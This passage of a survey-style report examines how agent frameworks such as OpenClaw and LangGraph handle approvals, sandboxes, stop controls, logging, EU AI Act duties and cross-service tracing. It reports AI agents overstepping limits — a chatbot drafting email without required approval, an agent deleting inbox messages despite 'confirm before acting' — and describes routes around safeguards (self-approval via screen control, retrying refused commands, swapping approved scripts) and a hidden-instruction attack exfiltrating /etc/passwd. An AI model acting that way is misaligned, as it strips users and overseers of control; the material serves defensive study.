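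By late November the reviewer could also allow medium-risk commands, or refuse a command and give the agent a reason. The agent can then try something safer. On the main machine, OpenClaw asks a person after three refusals in a row.

The blog post's list doesn't include the user's request. A reviewer with only the listed information can see that a command to erase the home folder is dangerous, but it can't tell whether the user wanted a particular draft deleted. It would therefore have difficulty catching overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user asked for.

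OpenClaw tells the reviewer to treat the command text as untrusted and to leave the decision to a person if that text contains an attempt to influence the decision. This is another prompt instruction, so it can fail. Anthropic says of its own automated approvals that any probabilistic defence will sometimes miss. Code limits the effect of a mistake, because a wrong approval allows only one execution, and a machine that the operator has set to deny all commands still denies them.

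These modes also apply only to commands. If the email agent archives messages through a plug-in, the call does not go to the command reviewer. Plug-ins can request approval through a separate system with its own settings.

### How LangGraph pauses for a person

In LangGraph, the developer chooses where the program waits for approval by calling a function named `interrupt` at that point. The developer also needs a checkpointer, which saves the run's state, and a thread ID, which identifies the saved run to continue.

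This simplified node asks the user before archiving, but has a mistake in its first line:

```
def archive_step(state):
    send_email("I am about to archive your newsletters")

    answer = interrupt({"action": "archive", "ids": state.ids})

    if answer.type == "reject":
        return {"result": "The user refused"}
    if answer.type == "edit":
        ids = answer.ids
    else:
        ids = state.ids

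    archive_messages(ids)
    return {"result": "Archived"}
```

Here is what happens if the agent has selected 48 messages, including the three electricity bills:

1. The node sends the email and reaches `interrupt`.
2. `interrupt` raises a special exception, which ends the function early. LangGraph catches it, saves the state in a checkpoint and passes the list of messages to the application, which shows it to the user.
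3. The run waits, with no time limit. If the checkpoint is in a database, the run can survive a restart of the program.
4. The user takes the three bills off the list. The application resumes the run with the same thread ID and sends the edited list.
5. LangGraph calls `archive_step` again from its first line, so the user gets a second email. This time `interrupt` returns the user's answer instead of pausing, and the node archives 45 messages.

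LangGraph restarts the node because the exception discards the function's local variables and its position in the code. The checkpoint saves the state that the nodes share, but it does not save either of these. LangChain warns that all code before the pause will run again.

The second email goes out even if the user refuses, because LangGraph has to run the node again to deliver the refusal. If the node has another pause later, resuming from that one sends a third email. Putting the archive call itself before the pause would be worse, because it would run before the user could approve it and again after they answered, even if they refused.

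The simplest fix is to send the email after the pause, or in a separate node that finishes before the pause begins. Another is to make the operation idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Sending an email is not idempotent, though archiving a message normally is. Even an action after the pause can repeat if the node crashes between performing it and finishing, because a retry reruns the node.

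Circumstances can also change during a long pause. If the agent makes the list on Friday and the user approves it on Monday, some of the messages may have become important in between. LangChain advises developers to recheck external conditions before the agent acts, and to confirm that the permission still holds if someone could have withdrawn it.

Programmers often wrap risky code in a block that catches every exception, so that one error doesn't crash the program. If they do this around `interrupt`, the block also catches the exception that `interrupt` uses to pause the agent, so it never reaches LangGraph. Depending on what the code does next, the agent could carry on without approval.

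The other trap affects nodes with several pauses. LangGraph matches answers to pauses by their order, so if the code skips a question when the node reruns, LangGraph can apply an answer to the wrong question. For example, it could treat a user's approval to archive newsletters as approval to delete attachments.

LangGraph passes back whatever value the application supplies, so the application and the node have to agree on which values mean approve, edit or reject. An older LangChain guide includes a ready-made wrapper for any tool. The wrapper lets a person accept the call, edit it or send the model written feedback in place of the tool's result, but it has no separate option to reject. Newer versions can check that an answer has the right format, but the developer still has to make sure it comes from someone authorized to give it.

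Interrupts can stop only the actions that the developer thought to add them to. They also show the user only the information the developer chose to include. The example above sends message identifiers, so a user couldn't tell whether one of the messages was an electricity bill. The developer would need to add senders and subject lines.

### What an OpenClaw approval covers

When OpenClaw asks for approval to run a command, the user can allow it once, always allow it if the command is eligible, or refuse. In the documentation from before version 2.0, requests expired after 30 minutes by default. OpenClaw can send requests to Slack, Telegram or another chat app, but people who see a request there can't necessarily answer it. On Telegram and Discord, for instance, only people on a list of approvers can answer.

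Suppose the agent asks to run `python3 cleanup.py`, and the user opens the file, finds it harmless and approves. If OpenClaw remembered only the text of the command, the agent or another program could then replace the contents of `cleanup.py`, and the new code would run under the user's earlier approval.

OpenClaw tries to prevent this by tying the approval to the exact command, its arguments, the working directory and the file. It checks the file again just before running it and refuses if the contents have changed. If it can't identify exactly one file, it refuses to run the command even if someone has approved it. This rules out some ordinary developer commands, such as scripts that a package manager looks up by name. OpenClaw's documentation recommends a sandbox for those, or a broader rule if the operator accepts the risk.

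The check covers the script but not everything the script uses. If `cleanup.py` loads code from a second file, someone can change that file and the approval will still stand. For this reason, OpenClaw describes the file check as best-effort.

Code written directly into a command, such as `python -c` followed by a program, is also hard to check because there is no separate file to inspect. OpenClaw's `strictInlineEval` setting makes it ask for approval or an automated review of many such commands, even in `full` mode, although some sessions with full access bypass it. The setting is off by default.

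An agent that can control the screen might approve its own requests by clicking the approval button. On a Mac, OpenClaw hides its approval windows from the agent's screenshots and blocks OpenClaw's built-in mouse and keyboard control while a request is waiting. These protections don't cover browser automation or third-party control software on the same machine. OpenClaw advises against combining command approvals with unrestricted computer control when the operator doesn't trust the model.

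Refusing a command stops only that command. After the agent gets the refusal, it may try a different command that achieves the same thing. An approval system that checks each call separately can also miss harm that results from several calls together, such as reading a private file and then uploading it.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits the damage even when nobody recognises a bad action. For OpenClaw, this protection is off by default.

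When an operator turns on isolation, OpenClaw uses a Docker container by default, a common way to isolate programs on one machine. The container has no network connection, can't change its own system files and has an empty workspace instead of the user's files. An operator can connect folders from the host, but by default OpenClaw blocks sensitive ones such as `~/.ssh`, which usually contains login keys. If the standard container image is missing, commands fail until the operator builds it.

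An intermediate mode sandboxes every session except the agent's main one. Group chats then run in a container, while the owner's direct conversation still has access to the real machine. This makes sense if the main concern is strangers in a group chat, but it doesn't help if the owner asks the agent to summarise a malicious web page in the main conversation.

OpenClaw's central process, the Gateway, runs on the host, outside the container, and so does any plug-in running in it. Commands that the operator has allowed to run in "elevated" mode also run on the host. Even an agent in a perfectly sealed container could archive the wrong messages through a mail plug-in in the Gateway, because the mailbox is outside the container too.

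Strict isolation also interferes with useful work. Without a network connection, for example, the agent can't download a software package it needs. Operators have to loosen the sandbox's restrictions for such tasks, and each exception gives a mistaken or manipulated agent more access.

Two coding agents combine sandboxes and approvals in other ways. OpenClaw's blog post describes a Codex setting that lets ordinary work in the project folder go ahead but requires review for network access and writes elsewhere. Claude Code, Anthropic's closed coding agent, originally asked for permission at each turn. Anthropic presents its sandbox partly as a way to reduce these prompts, since commands can run more freely inside boundaries set in advance.

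| Framework | Approvals | Sandbox | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph | Only where the developer adds them; a pause has no time limit | Left to the developer | A tool without a pause runs at once |
| OpenClaw, November 2026 | Off by default for commands on the host | Off by default; no network once on | The Gateway and elevated commands stay outside |
| Codex CLI, with automated review | For network access and writes outside the project | Agent can write in the project folder | MCP tools need their own safeguards |
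| Claude Code (closed) | Originally at each turn; a newer mode automates safer ones | Limits files and network for shell commands | Other tools need separate controls |

The Codex row describes a setting that an operator can choose, so it says little about what a new user gets.

### What OpenClaw 2.0 changed

Version 2.0 came out in August 2026 after nearly seven weeks without a release. According to OpenClaw, 933 people contributed to it, and it contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever merged. OpenClaw's security notes, *v2026.8.1*, are the project's own account of its work. They are good evidence of what the developers changed and which limits they know about, but not of how well the changes hold up under attack.

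Each approval request now has one lasting record that a user can see from a browser or phone, and the first valid answer settles the request. Stopping a run cancels its pending requests. For scheduled tasks, a permanent approval applies to one exact command in one specific job and lapses if someone changes the job in any important way. Users can list and revoke these approvals.

Several of the listed bug fixes make OpenClaw require approval for commands it had previously missed, including ones hidden inside other commands and ones that used an abbreviated option to run code. An operator who had turned approvals on before August may have had less protection than the settings indicated.

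At least one rule is now looser. In June, the host's policy overrode the agent's own settings if it was stricter. The November documentation makes an exception for sessions with full access on the main machine. Only administrators can grant full access. Sessions from before the upgrade keep their old permissions unless someone assigns them a new mode.

Sandboxing stayed off by default in 2.0, TechSpot reports. When a session with an outside guest requires a sandbox, each guest now gets a separate one, but this protection doesn't extend to further sessions that the guest's session creates. OpenClaw also catches more attempts to reach files outside an approved folder through a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. It checks the link shortly before using it, so another program could briefly have a chance to change where the link points.

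The largest change for passwords and other secrets is a new store with two kinds of entry. The agent's commands can read one kind directly. The other kind is protected: OpenClaw can insert the secret into an encrypted web request to an approved address, so the secret never reaches the model. This only works for commands that run on the main machine and send their traffic through OpenClaw's proxy, and not, for example, for commands in containers or on remote machines.

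OpenClaw stores secrets unencrypted on disk and relies on file permissions to keep other people out. Those permissions offer little protection from commands that run under the same account as OpenClaw, and by default the agent can run such commands without asking. The new store keeps passwords out of the conversation and the transcript, but a manipulated agent on a default installation could probably still read them from the disk. Sandboxing the agent or running its commands under a different account would make this much harder.

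### Stopping and undoing

A user can interrupt OpenClaw by sending a stop phrase in the chat. A February 2026 release extended the list of phrases to include "stop openclaw", "please stop", "do not do that" and equivalents in several other languages. OpenClaw's code triggers the stop only when the phrase is the whole message. A user in a hurry is quite likely to write something longer, such as "please stop archiving my bills", which apparently goes to the model as an ordinary instruction that it may or may not follow.

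Users also can't always stop an action that has started. When a user revokes a permanent approval for a scheduled task, OpenClaw blocks later runs, but a run that has just passed its final check may still go ahead. If OpenClaw 2.0 loses contact with another machine during a command, it reports the result as unknown and does not retry. This avoids running the command twice, but someone has to find out whether it ran at all.

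Saved states let people return to an earlier point in a run. LangGraph saves checkpoints, and Amplifying's *OpenClaw*, a profile on a site that tracks coding agents, reports that recent releases of OpenClaw can rewind a session or restore a saved copy. These features restore the agent's own records. Rewinding the newsletter run to just before the archive call would remove the call from the agent's history but leave the bills in the archive. The agent might then archive messages again with no record of having done so before.

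An operator can undo the action itself only by taking a second action, such as moving the messages back to the inbox, and some actions can't be undone. To undo an action, the operator needs the arguments of the original call, saved somewhere that a rewind won't erase.

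## Reviews that compare many agents

The documentation of a framework such as OpenClaw or LangGraph covers only that framework. Three reviews from 2026 compare many agents using the same questions. Two rely almost entirely on what companies publish about their own products. The third also includes hands-on trials, which revealed a setting that did not work as labeled.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

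Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected public information on 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates and then applied three sets of criteria:

- **Agency.** The agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things outside the conversation and cope with loosely described tasks.
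- **Impact.** One sign of importance was enough, such as 10,000 web searches, 20,000 GitHub stars or a developer worth at least $1 billion.
- **Practicality.** Members of the public had to be able to use the agent for general tasks without programming.

The last criterion excludes development frameworks such as LangGraph. OpenClaw, which was five weeks old at the cutoff, is also missing. The final list has 12 chat applications, 13 enterprise platforms and five browser agents. Only seven of the 30 have an open-source framework: Alibaba's MobileAgent, Browser Use, ByteDance's Agent TARS, Google's Gemini CLI, n8n, OpenAI's Codex and WRITER. The Index is therefore much better evidence about well-known products than about open frameworks.

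Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, grouped into six categories: the product, the company and its accountability, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with websites and other systems, and safety and evaluation. A second person checked every entry. The table shows some of the counts that matter most for oversight.

| Publicly documented feature | Agents out of 30 |
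| --- | --- |
| Detailed trace of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summary of reasoning, without a detailed trace of tool calls | 6 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A "watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 |
| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

Some of the 20 stop controls are crude. On certain enterprise platforms, a customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Four agents run autonomously but have no documented stop option, and two of them, MobileAgent and n8n, are open source. The missing documentation may matter less to someone who runs n8n on their own server, because they can still kill the process. But an operator who kills a process halfway through a task has to work out which actions had already happened.

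The largest gaps are in safety information. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in the eight safety fields, compared with 227 of all 1,350 entries in the Index. Enterprise agents had the most missing safety information (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%). The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, though nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks.

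Openness about safety was unrelated to whether an agent's code was open. The closed-source Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and the open-source Codex was one of three with documented third-party testing. Both come from large AI companies that already publish safety reports on their models, which probably explains their safety disclosures better than their licences do.

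The researchers marked an entry "None found" when they found nothing public and "None" when they had confirmed that a feature was absent. A company with a "None found" entry may therefore have done something it didn't publish. Enterprise companies in particular may give customers documents that outsiders never see. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

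The first edition of the Index, which Casper and colleagues published in February 2025, covered more systems than the second, but in less depth. Many came from academic groups, which were also more likely to answer questions. The selection rules changed so much between editions that a difference in counts would not show that agents in general had changed. Both editions found a shortage of safety information and a growing number of new agents.

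### What people see when an agent asks permission

The second review covers more of the open frameworks. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) studied the public documentation of 21 production systems as of April 2026, including OpenClaw, LangChain, CrewAI, Gemini CLI and Microsoft Agent Framework. They counted 15 systems that can ask a person for approval during a run, 16 that let people set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 that let people write policies.

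These counts are approximate. The paper's detailed list of approval designs names only 13 products. Its list of policies has 14 entries, but three of them belong to Claude Code and two to the code editor Cursor, so it covers 11 products. The descriptions of individual designs are more useful than the totals. Wang and colleagues sort the designs along six dimensions:

| Dimension | Common designs | Rarer designs |
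| --- | --- | --- |
| What the person approves | One command or tool call | A whole plan, as in the coding agent Devin |
| How much one approval covers | One command or one tool | An amount that depends on the estimated risk |
| What triggers the request | Any action, a listed dangerous pattern, or an attempt to leave the sandbox | The agent's own low confidence, an option in Microsoft Agent Framework |
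| Possible answers | Allow or refuse, often with an option to remember the choice | Edit the action first, as in LangChain |
| How the product reduces the number of requests | "Always allow" | Approval of a plan in place of its steps |
| What the person sees | The raw command, or even less | An explanation of the risk, or a summary with details on demand |

The typical prompt therefore shows one line of technical text next to a button that gives the agent more freedom by preventing similar questions in future. In most of the products, permissions can grow during a session but not shrink, and few products show users how much they have allowed so far. Users get better information mostly for other kinds of decision. For example, Claude Code shows the exact changes to a file before the user approves an edit, but its prompt for a command shows only the command.

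Sandboxes avoid these permanent new permissions. Anthropic reports 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code when commands inside the sandbox run automatically, though this helps only if the sandbox's limits are sensible. Another approach is to ask the user only about risky actions. RTBAS, a research prototype of this approach, stopped every targeted attack in its developers' experiments and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. Wang and colleagues found no product that had adopted it, although OpenClaw's newer `auto` mode, which uses an automated reviewer, is similar.

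Written policies tend to give the least reliable protection to the people with the least technical knowledge. Ordinary users mostly write plain-language instructions, which no code enforces, while developers and administrators can write enforced rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway.

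None of the 21 products checked actions by having a model compare them with the user's request, even though researchers had proposed several ways to do it. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that companies have found human decisions more reliable. That doesn't follow, since companies may also prefer to ask the user because prompts are cheap to build or make the user responsible for mistakes. The finding was also out of date within weeks, when other researchers saw a product infer permission from what its user had asked for.

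### When a documented setting does something else

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposals for user-controlled permissions, mostly from academic papers, with five commercial agents. They judged the proposals by three goals:

- Twelve proposals keep the user's effort low, for example by letting people write rules in ordinary language or by predicting the rules from the task.
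- Eleven express the rules in a precise formal system, which leaves less room for interpretation.
- Twelve enforce the rules without leaving the decision to a model, so the same action should always get the same answer.

The review concludes that no proposal achieves all three, but it lists a system called FORGE under each of them. Users of FORGE write rules in ordinary language, a model translates them into a formal language, and ordinary code enforces the translated rules. The combination therefore seems less hypothetical than the review suggests, although the model could still mistranslate a rule.

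Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Commercial agents usually do better on this, but they rely heavily on repeated prompts. When they avoid prompts, they tend to leave the decision to a model that users can't inspect or fully control.

To test the products, Michael and Roesner set up fresh accounts, connected a Gmail account or a folder, and gave each agent the same kinds of task under each available setting. They then revoked the permission and tried again. The tests took place in May and June 2026, with some repeats in July:

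- The Claude chatbot has three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes created an email draft without asking. A log in the browser recorded that the call needed no approval, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.
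- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, offered no way to withdraw access to a folder once the user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions kept it.
- ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and had no way to approve anything in advance.
- ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. It could open Gmail there without the approval that the chat mode required.
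- Codex had a clear switch for automated review, which was off by default. Once on, it applied to every tool in the session.

A review of documentation would have recorded the first product as asking for approval and missed the drafts. Such a review also can't show whether people leave a feature on, so even an accurate count of products with approval features doesn't measure how many users are asked. Wang and colleagues list OpenClaw among the products with runtime approval and describe its default as partly closed. Yet in April 2026, when their review ended, OpenClaw by default ran commands on the user's machine without asking.

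The hands-on tests covered only five agents from two companies and a handful of simple tasks, so they show that a setting can fail but not how often. Michael and Roesner also treated all five products as closed and did not examine their internal code, where open frameworks should have an advantage.

### Does open code make agents easier to oversee?

The Claude example is the strongest argument for open code. To find the exception, the researchers had to notice an unexpected draft, look through the browser's log and repeat the test. If OpenClaw had a similar exception, anyone could look for it in the code that controls when the agent asks the user. They could then remove it and share the fix. If a model made that decision, the code would at least show that it did, though not what the model would decide in a particular case.

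Open code also lets people add oversight features the developers left out. An operator can record approvals next to tool calls, write a stop control, or connect a tamper-evident log such as Halo-record. A customer of a closed product usually has to wait for the company to add these features.

But the same freedom lets an operator delete the log or remove the approval step. Closed code is only a partial defence, because Claude Code has a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic can withdraw that mode in a later version, but nobody can stop a determined operator from changing their own copy of OpenClaw. Nobody can recall installed copies either, so the security fixes in OpenClaw 2.0 protect only people who upgraded. A company that runs an agent on its own servers, by contrast, can correct it for all customers at once.

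The third objection is that nobody except the person running a self-hosted agent can see what it does. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three measures for this problem: identifiers that show when an agent is acting, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. These are easiest to introduce when one company runs agents for many users. When people run their own agents, there is no such company, so the paper considers relying on other businesses the agents depend on, including providers of computing power and online services.

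How much those businesses can see depends on the installation. If OpenClaw uses a remote model, the model's provider receives the prompts and tool results. The email provider sees requests to archive messages, but not the instructions behind them. If both the model and the files are on the user's own computer, there may be no outside observer. Almost all the agents in the Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so three companies could observe a great deal. Using them as monitors would mean letting them examine a lot of private correspondence, and Chan and colleagues themselves discuss both the privacy risks and the concentration of power.

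Online services can only apply rules to agents they recognise. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents they reviewed published stable technical details that let websites identify them, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. Browser Use, one of the open agents, advertised that it could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

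People also disagree about whether agents should have to identify themselves. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user is like a human assistant, and so need not follow websites' rules for automated crawlers. Amazon objected that Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent, and the dispute went to court. In a 2025 follow-up, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and other colleagues proposed shared systems outside the agents, including ways to link an action to a particular agent or user. If services refused requests without such a link, self-hosted agents would be more visible, but small open projects and users with good reasons to remain anonymous would face more difficulty.

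On balance, open code makes it easier to check how an oversight mechanism works and to improve it. It doesn't make it easier to find out what a particular operator is doing, and it makes safeguards harder to impose on operators who don't want them. For a company that wants to supervise its own agent, being able to check and improve the mechanism will usually matter more than these limits. Someone harmed by a stranger's agent gets little help from public source code without the record of that agent's run.

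### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act can require an operator to keep such records and supervise the system, but its main duties apply only to high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. An agent that archives newsletters would not normally count, but the same framework could become part of a high-risk system if a company used it to rank job applicants.

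The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Four articles matter most here:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.
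- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.
- Article 26 requires deployers to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

None of these articles requires a person to approve every tool call, or a log to contain every prompt. But a hosted trace that disappears after 14 days would be too short-lived to serve as the company's only log. The duty to keep logs "under their control" would fall mainly on the company running a self-hosted agent, because the developers of an open framework never receive its logs.

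Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems. The Act's ban on certain practices and its transparency rules still apply to exempted systems. Among other things, the transparency rules require systems to be designed so that people know when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people this by default for 21 of the 30 agents they reviewed.

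A company that turns a general-purpose agent into a high-risk system can become its provider and take on the duties that come with that role. It may get little help from the framework's developers. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), suppliers of open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose models, don't have to sign an agreement to provide information and technical access. The company can read the code but may have to write much of the required documentation itself.

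None of the four articles yet binds high-risk systems. On 8 July 2026, the EU adopted an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) lists delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities among the reasons for the later dates.

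The amendments leave the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 unchanged. However, a new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit some duties, including those on logging and human oversight, for AI in certain regulated products whose own safety laws offer at least equal protection. The Commission cannot limit Article 26 in this way. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the limits apply.

Developers also lack official technical standards for most of these duties. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A company that builds a recruitment agent on an open framework therefore has to decide for itself which tool calls, approvals and results an adequate log should contain.

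## Prototypes that follow an agent across services

An agent that pays a small company's bills might read an invoice in the mailbox, add a line to a shared spreadsheet and send money to the supplier. The email provider logs that an app opened a message at 10:02. The spreadsheet's history shows an edit from an employee's account, and the payment company records a transfer of €4,200 made with a valid key. If the invoice turns out to be fake, nothing in these three records links the payment to the email that contained it.

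The framework's own trace lists all three tool calls in order, but it records only what happens inside the framework. If the payment tool is on a remote MCP server, the trace contains the request and the reply but not what the server did in between. Following the payment further requires every program on the way to record the same identifier.

### Passing one identifier along

An MCP call starts in the host, the application the user works with. According to *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025), the host passes the model's request to an MCP client, which sends it to the server and returns the answer.

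The identifier travels in a field named `traceparent`, which comes from a web standard, W3C's *Trace Context*. The field is one line of text. It contains a 32-digit identifier for the trace, a 16-digit identifier for the span that made the call, and a flag that indicates whether the caller is recording. For the payment, the process goes like this:

1. The host opens a span for the payment call, inside the trace of the current run.
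2. The client copies the identifiers of the trace and the span into `traceparent`, in the request's `_meta` field.
3. The MCP server reads the field and opens its own span, with the same trace identifier and the host's span as the parent.
4. The server contacts the payment company over the web. It puts a new `traceparent` in a request header, with its own span as the parent.
5. Each program exports its spans. A monitoring service that receives all of them can show the whole payment as one tree.

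The version of MCP dated 28 July 2026 standardizes the names of these fields. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), several tools already worked this way, and shared names let one trace follow a call from the host through the server to whatever the server contacts next.

The same version drops sessions. Previously, a remote server could give each client a session number to send with every request, and the server's operator could use it to group that client's calls. A server that needs to keep track of state between calls can now issue a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The handle appears in the agent's trace if the framework records arguments. But a server that issues no handle and ignores `traceparent` has less information for grouping calls than before.

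Servers could also send log messages to the client through MCP. The project now discourages this in favour of OpenTelemetry, although the old method will keep working for at least a year. With OpenTelemetry, whoever runs the server decides where its logs go, so the person running the agent may no longer receive them.

### Where the chain breaks

If one program drops the identifier, the trace splits in two. This can happen simply because two programs use different names for it. Adrian Cole proposed the same convention for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to agents, because one side might write `traceparent` while the other looks for `otel.traceparent`.

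Open frameworks and libraries also differ in how much of the tracing they handle. According to Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*, the framework adds the identifiers to outgoing tool calls, but its code for receiving them covers only MCP servers that run in the same process. MCP's official Ruby library passes the fields to the server unchanged and leaves the developer to connect them to a tracing system, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. In the open-source Docker Agent, the tracing helpers do nothing when telemetry is off, according to its pkg.go.dev page (2026). An operator who turns telemetry off for privacy therefore probably also breaks the trace for every server the agent calls.

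Companies often put a gateway between their agents and MCP servers, and the gateway also has to pass the identifiers on. IBM's open-source ContextForge reads the incoming trace identifier, opens its own span and forwards the trace context in its request headers. It can also forward labels, such as the user or customer a request belongs to. These labels make traces easier to search, but an operator should check which outside services receive them.

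Queues cause a less obvious break in the trace. Suppose the payment server responds "accepted", puts the transfer in a queue and lets a background worker send it a minute later. Unless the queued item includes the trace identifiers, the worker starts a new trace. *Backstitch* (2026), a study of how production services lose trace context, points out that this new trace looks just like one from a job that nobody requested, such as a nightly report. Copying the context into every background job is also unsafe. In the programming language Go, for example, the object that carries the trace context can also carry a deadline, so a job that inherits it may stop when the original request ends.

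The same problem arises when agents send each other messages. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a working system of five agents that communicate through A2A, a standard for messages between agents. Each agent logs its own model and tool calls, which is enough to find out which agent was slow. But the system doesn't pass trace identifiers over A2A, so anyone following one request has to join the logs of every agent it reached. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a remedy in which the sender puts the trace context in the message, and the recipient restores it and records the link.

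An outside company can receive a trace identifier without sharing its spans. The payment company may record the bill agent's trace identifier in its own monitoring system, where the small company can't see it. The identifier also doesn't prove who sent a request, since any program can write any value in the field.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a way to trace chains in which each agent passes part of a task to the next and nobody sees the whole chain. Every agent signs a record of what it delegated and links it cryptographically to the previous agent's record. The records also specify which agents may take part and when the task must be finished. An outside auditor can then reconstruct the chain and work out which agent broke the rules. As with a hash-chained log, this protects a record once it has been made, but an agent can still sign a false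 statement.

### Why a trace may not match a task

An unbroken trace shows which call led to which, but the person investigating the fake invoice also wants to know everything the agent did under the instruction to pay the bills. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that ordinary logs and traces can't show this in general. They work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells monitoring software.

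In one example, an agent works on two tasks at once. Trace A contains two reads and a write in Google Drive. Trace B contains a read and a post in Slack, and a read in Confluence, a company wiki. The logs don't show which task the Confluence read belongs to. The agent may have opened the page for the second task, or for the first task in a new trace because an earlier attempt failed, and the logs would be identical in both cases.

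Mishra and Sharad compare two explanations, grouping by trace and grouping by tool, but these produce the same groups because every Drive action is in trace A. Their argument still holds, since it requires only one other grouping that fits the logs, and there are many.

Mishra and Sharad put a gateway between the agents and their tools. The gateway attaches a delegation identifier to each call as it runs, and a separate structure records which delegations came from which. A session number on every action would not be enough, because subagents may have their own sessions, retries can start new ones, and a plain number doesn't record that one agent handed part of its task to another. The gateway also translates each tool's operations into a few common verbs, starting with read, write, share and invoke. An investigator can then look up everything the agent and its subagents read or shared as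 a result of one instruction.

A trace identifier may be enough for someone who gives one agent one task at a time. The extra structure matters more in a company where many people share agents. Even there, it shows only whose authority an action ran under. If a hidden instruction in an email leads the bill agent to pay a thief, the payment is still attributed to the instruction to pay the bills.

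### Recording inside the framework

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a Python package that records an agent's method calls. The developer passes the agent to a function that wraps each of its public methods. When the bill agent calls its payment method, the wrapper writes a start event with a summary of the arguments, runs the original method, and then writes a second event with the duration and a summary of the result. If the method fails, the wrapper records the error and passes it on, so the agent behaves as it would without the recorder.

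AgentTrace sorts its records into three groups, or "surfaces":

- The operational surface covers the agent's method calls.
- The cognitive surface covers prompts, answers, and any reasoning or plan that the model returns in a marked section.
- The contextual surface covers contact with the outside world, such as web requests and database queries. AgentTrace gets these by modifying common Python libraries while the program runs.

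All three share trace identifiers, so a reader can go from a passage of reasoning to the method call and then to the web request.

Recording inside the framework makes this kind of meaning easy to capture, but the wrapper records only what passes through it. If the agent runs a shell command that starts another program, the modified Python libraries don't affect that program. The agent's reasoning is available only if the provider returns it in readable form, and Codex CLI, for instance, receives only part of it in that form. Contextual events go mainly to OpenTelemetry by default, so someone who reads only the local log files may miss the agent's contact with outside services.

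AlSayyad and colleagues describe AgentTrace's overhead as low, because a typical call produces only two events and the export runs in the background. They present a design and describe working code but report no measurements or experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how complete AgentTrace's records are or how much it slows an agent down.

### Recording at the boundary

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and monitors an agent without changing its code. The open-source program uses eBPF, a feature that lets small, safety-checked programs run inside the Linux operating system. An agent has to use the network to reach a remote model and the operating system to open files or start programs, so AgentSight monitors both.

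Traffic to the model is encrypted on the network. AgentSight attaches a probe to the functions in OpenSSL, a common encryption library, that the agent's program uses to send and receive text. The probe copies the text before encryption on the way out and after decryption on the way in. A second set of probes reports new processes, opened files and network connections, but only for the agent and the programs it starts. AgentSight then matches model responses to system events using three clues:

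- whether the process descends from the agent's own process
- whether the event came shortly after the response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds
- whether a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the event

Finally, a second language model reads the matched record and looks for anything suspicious.

In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a program. The README file sent the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction to read `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts, and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole attack and reduced 521 events to 37. The second model gave it a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the stated goal. By then the file had already left the machine, so AgentSight detected the attack but didn't prevent it.

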